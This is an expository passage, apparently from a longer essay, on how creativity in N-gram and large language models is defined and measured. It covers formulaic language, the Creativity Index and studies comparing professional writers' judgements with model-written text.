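People keep meeting new things and naming them after a corpus has been collected. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, mention "mansplaining", a word speakers made up for something they wanted to talk about. An N-gram model of letters built from an older corpus could spell the word by chance, but it would be no more likely to do so when a man was explaining something to a woman who already knew it.

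The linguist Geoffrey Sampson distinguishes F-creativity, which uses fixed rules to make new expressions, from E-creativity, which extends the rules. He treats the difference as a matter of degree. What Chomsky calls the creative aspect of language use is mostly F-creativity, because speakers freely use principles that stay the same. An N-gram model has a limited form of F-creativity, since it can recombine pieces of its corpus. It can't extend its own rules, because its output doesn't change its table of counts unless someone adds that output to the corpus and counts again.

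Margaret Boden, a philosopher who studied creativity in people and computers, also distinguished working within rules from changing them. When Charles Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", he was working within English grammar, which allows any number of adjectives before a noun. Arnold Schoenberg changed the rules of music when he wrote atonal pieces, because he dropped the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key. A bigram model can pile up adjectives as Dickens did. A smoothed one also breaks rules of English, as in "cat cat", but it breaks them all indiscriminately, while Schoenberg dropped one rule and kept others.

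Dinu and colleagues tested word formation and metaphor with 24 students and 24 language models. One task was to coin a word for a person who relies completely on chatbots. Another was to invent words to go with "dog", "puppy" and "bark", such as "adogable". The models averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students 0.48. A short manual analysis suggested that the students were more inclined to E-creativity and the models to F-creativity. The scores are weak evidence, though, because all the students were non-native speakers of English and the scoring program was based on a language model, GPT-4.

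### How much speech is ready-made?

People often reuse phrases that they and others have said many times before, such as "I don't know what to say" or "at the end of the day". Linguists call such phrases formulaic language. The contrast so far assumes instead that a speaker builds every sentence from scratch.

In *Formulaic Language and Collocation*, Schmitt collects several estimates of how common formulaic language is. Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren analysed extracts of English by hand and classed 52 to 58 percent of the language as formulaic. Pauline Foster used different criteria and arrived at 32 percent. Douglas Biber and colleagues counted lexical bundles, sequences of words that recur often in a corpus, and found that they made up around 30 percent of the words in conversation and 21 percent in academic prose.

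The estimates vary because they use different definitions. Someone who analyses a text by hand can recognise a set phrase even if it is rare, whereas a lexical bundle only has to be frequent and may be a fragment such as "in the case of the". Lexical bundles are common N-grams, so an N-gram table records them directly.

Children rely on ready-made pieces even more. Colin Bannard and Elena Lieven found that between 86 and 97 percent of toddlers' utterances came from recurring strings. *Recycling utterances* (2014) argues that adults produce fluent speech in much the same way, by joining or overlapping pieces of utterances they have met before. *(De)Constructing sentences* applies the idea to informal conversation. Some pieces are fixed, like "Where's Daddy?", and others have an open slot, like "Do you want to …?" Using them saves effort, which helps explain how people speak and understand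 so quickly.

This sounds much like an N-gram model, which also makes new sentences by overlapping pieces of old ones. It suggests that people and N-gram models differ partly in degree when it comes to new wording. People still produce a lot of it. In the Wikipedia text that McCoy and colleagues studied, nearly a third of the three-word sequences were new.

Frames also have slots that can hold phrases of different lengths, which an N-gram table can't represent. "What's Mummy doing?" and "What's the man from next door doing?" both fit the frame "What's … doing?", but a trigram model predicts "doing" in the second question only from "next door", without using "What's". *(De)Constructing sentences* adds that adults arguably also have more abstract knowledge of language, which they acquire relatively late.

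Formulaic speech doesn't count against the third mark either. "I'm so sorry for your loss" is almost entirely formulaic, but the speaker still has to choose it to fit the occasion, since a phrase that is kind at a funeral would be baffling at a wedding. An N-gram model has no information about the occasion.

### New and appropriate

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, where "valuable" often means appropriate to the task. This "standard definition" does not mention freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often credit Immanuel Kant with anticipating the value condition, because he remarked that there can be "original nonsense". The product only has to be new to its creator, so Isaac Newton's calculus was creative even if Gottfried Leibniz had invented it first.

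By this definition, "the dog chased the cat" isn't creative when the small bigram model produces it, because it is in the corpus. "The dog chased the dog slept" is original but makes no sense. "The dog chased the bird" is original and makes sense, but whether it is appropriate depends on what someone wants to say with it.

Alison Hills and Alexander Bird don't accept the second condition. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. It is useless even to its inventor, but they think it may still be creative. Random text still isn't creative on their view, because they also require that someone produced the thing in the right way.

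*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) tests language models for both novelty and appropriateness. A model lists words in response to a cue, and its score depends on how far apart the words are in meaning. The score counts only if the words are related enough to the cue, so a model cannot do well with random words. All the models met this minimum, but the basic ones gave highly novel answers that were the least appropriate, while the advanced ones balanced novelty and appropriateness better.

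### The Creativity Index

Measures of N-gram novelty test only the first condition. The best known is the Creativity Index of Lu and colleagues. For each of a range of lengths L, it calculates the share of a text's words that are outside any run of at least L words also found on the web, then adds up these shares. These are the values for four strings, using the three-sentence corpus instead of the web.

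| String | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog chased the cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the dog chased the dog slept | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| the dog chased the bird | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| bird the chased dog the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last string is the third one backwards. It gets the highest possible score because none of its word pairs occur in the corpus.

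Looking up every run of words in a long text would take too many searches, so Lu and colleagues wrote DJ Search, a program that reuses earlier results. If "the dog chased the" occurs in the corpus, "dog chased the" must occur too, so the program only has to check whether it can extend that run. A text of W words needs at most 2W searches.

Nearly everything Lu and colleagues scored with the index made some sense, and they didn't apply it to scrambled sentences. Authors of classic literature such as Dickens and Hemingway scored highest among human writers. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made almost no difference to its score.

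### What professional writers judged creative

*Death of the Novel(ty)*, a 2025 study by Arkadiy Saakyan and colleagues, tested N-gram novelty against the judgement of 26 professional writers. The researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction. Two open models, OLMo and the larger OLMo-2, each wrote 25 passages from one-sentence summaries of the originals.

The writers read the passages closely and judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative if a writer answered yes to all three. Together with a small follow-up study, this produced 8,618 ratings of 2,783 expressions. The writers could also highlight other expressions they found creative.

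Saakyan and colleagues measured N-gram novelty by using infini-gram to calculate each expression's perplexity, based on trillions of tokens of the models' training text. Unusual word sequences have a high perplexity. For each increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity, the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative were 1.96 times as high.

This nearly doubles the odds, but they start very low. In the fitted statistical model, a typical rater has a 3.6 percent chance of judging a human-written expression of average novelty to be creative. The chance rises to 6.8 percent at one standard deviation above average novelty and to 12.5 percent at two.

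So N-gram novelty predicts creativity, but even very unusual wording is seldom creative. In the quarter of the data with the highest N-gram novelty, writers judged the expression not creative about 91 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the distinct expressions were not judged creative by any writer. Conversely, about 25 percent of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, and 8 percent were in the lowest quarter.

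The 91 percent figure is high partly because the writers rarely found anything creative, marking only 7 percent of the highlighted expressions as novel. Even if a perfect measure had selected a quarter of the expressions, most of those would not have been marked as novel. The creative expressions with low N-gram novelty are a more serious problem, because a cut-off low enough to include them would also include most ordinary prose.

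The line "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses common word sequences, but a writer praised how it showed the narrator's emotional disconnection from a partner. That effect depends on the rest of the story, which a measure of N-gram novelty ignores. OLMo-2's line "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" scored high on N-gram novelty, but a writer objected to its mixed metaphors.

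Saakyan and colleagues found that in text by OLMo and OLMo-2, expressions with higher N-gram novelty were less likely to make sense in context. They found no such relationship in text by professional authors, who could use unusual wording and still make sense. Like a smoothed N-gram model, the OLMo models made more mistakes as their wording became more unusual.

In a further test, though, expert writers compared imitations of famous authors, some by people and some by language models, and tended to prefer the one with the higher Creativity Index. Novelty ratings by GPT-5 predicted their choices slightly better.

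### Newer models

In the follow-up study, four of the writers rated passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that they would judge an expression creative were about half as high for either model's text as for human text. These figures date from 2025 and are based on only five passages per model.

Results from 2026 are more favourable to the models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares readers' ratings of 100 human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 stories by five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't prove that the newer models have caught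 up with professional writers, because Reddit stories are a less demanding standard than *New Yorker* fiction, and the readers rated whole stories instead of single expressions.

Tutone and colleagues also calculated each story's Creativity Index, with L from 5 to 12. The index's correlation with the readers' creativity ratings was only 0.07. Stories with a higher perplexity under Llama 3, a neural model, tended to get slightly lower ratings for effectiveness. A language model did no better as a judge, giving all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity. This is another reason to be cautious about the scores in the word-coining test.

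All these tests measure novelty and appropriateness, but not freedom from control by the situation, because the researchers gave the models their subjects.

How well a model writes also depends on the text it has learned from. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers with training in creative writing compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only a prompt, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7 percent of comparisons. After the models were trained further on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62 percent of the time. The 131 non-expert judges preferred the AI version in both cases.
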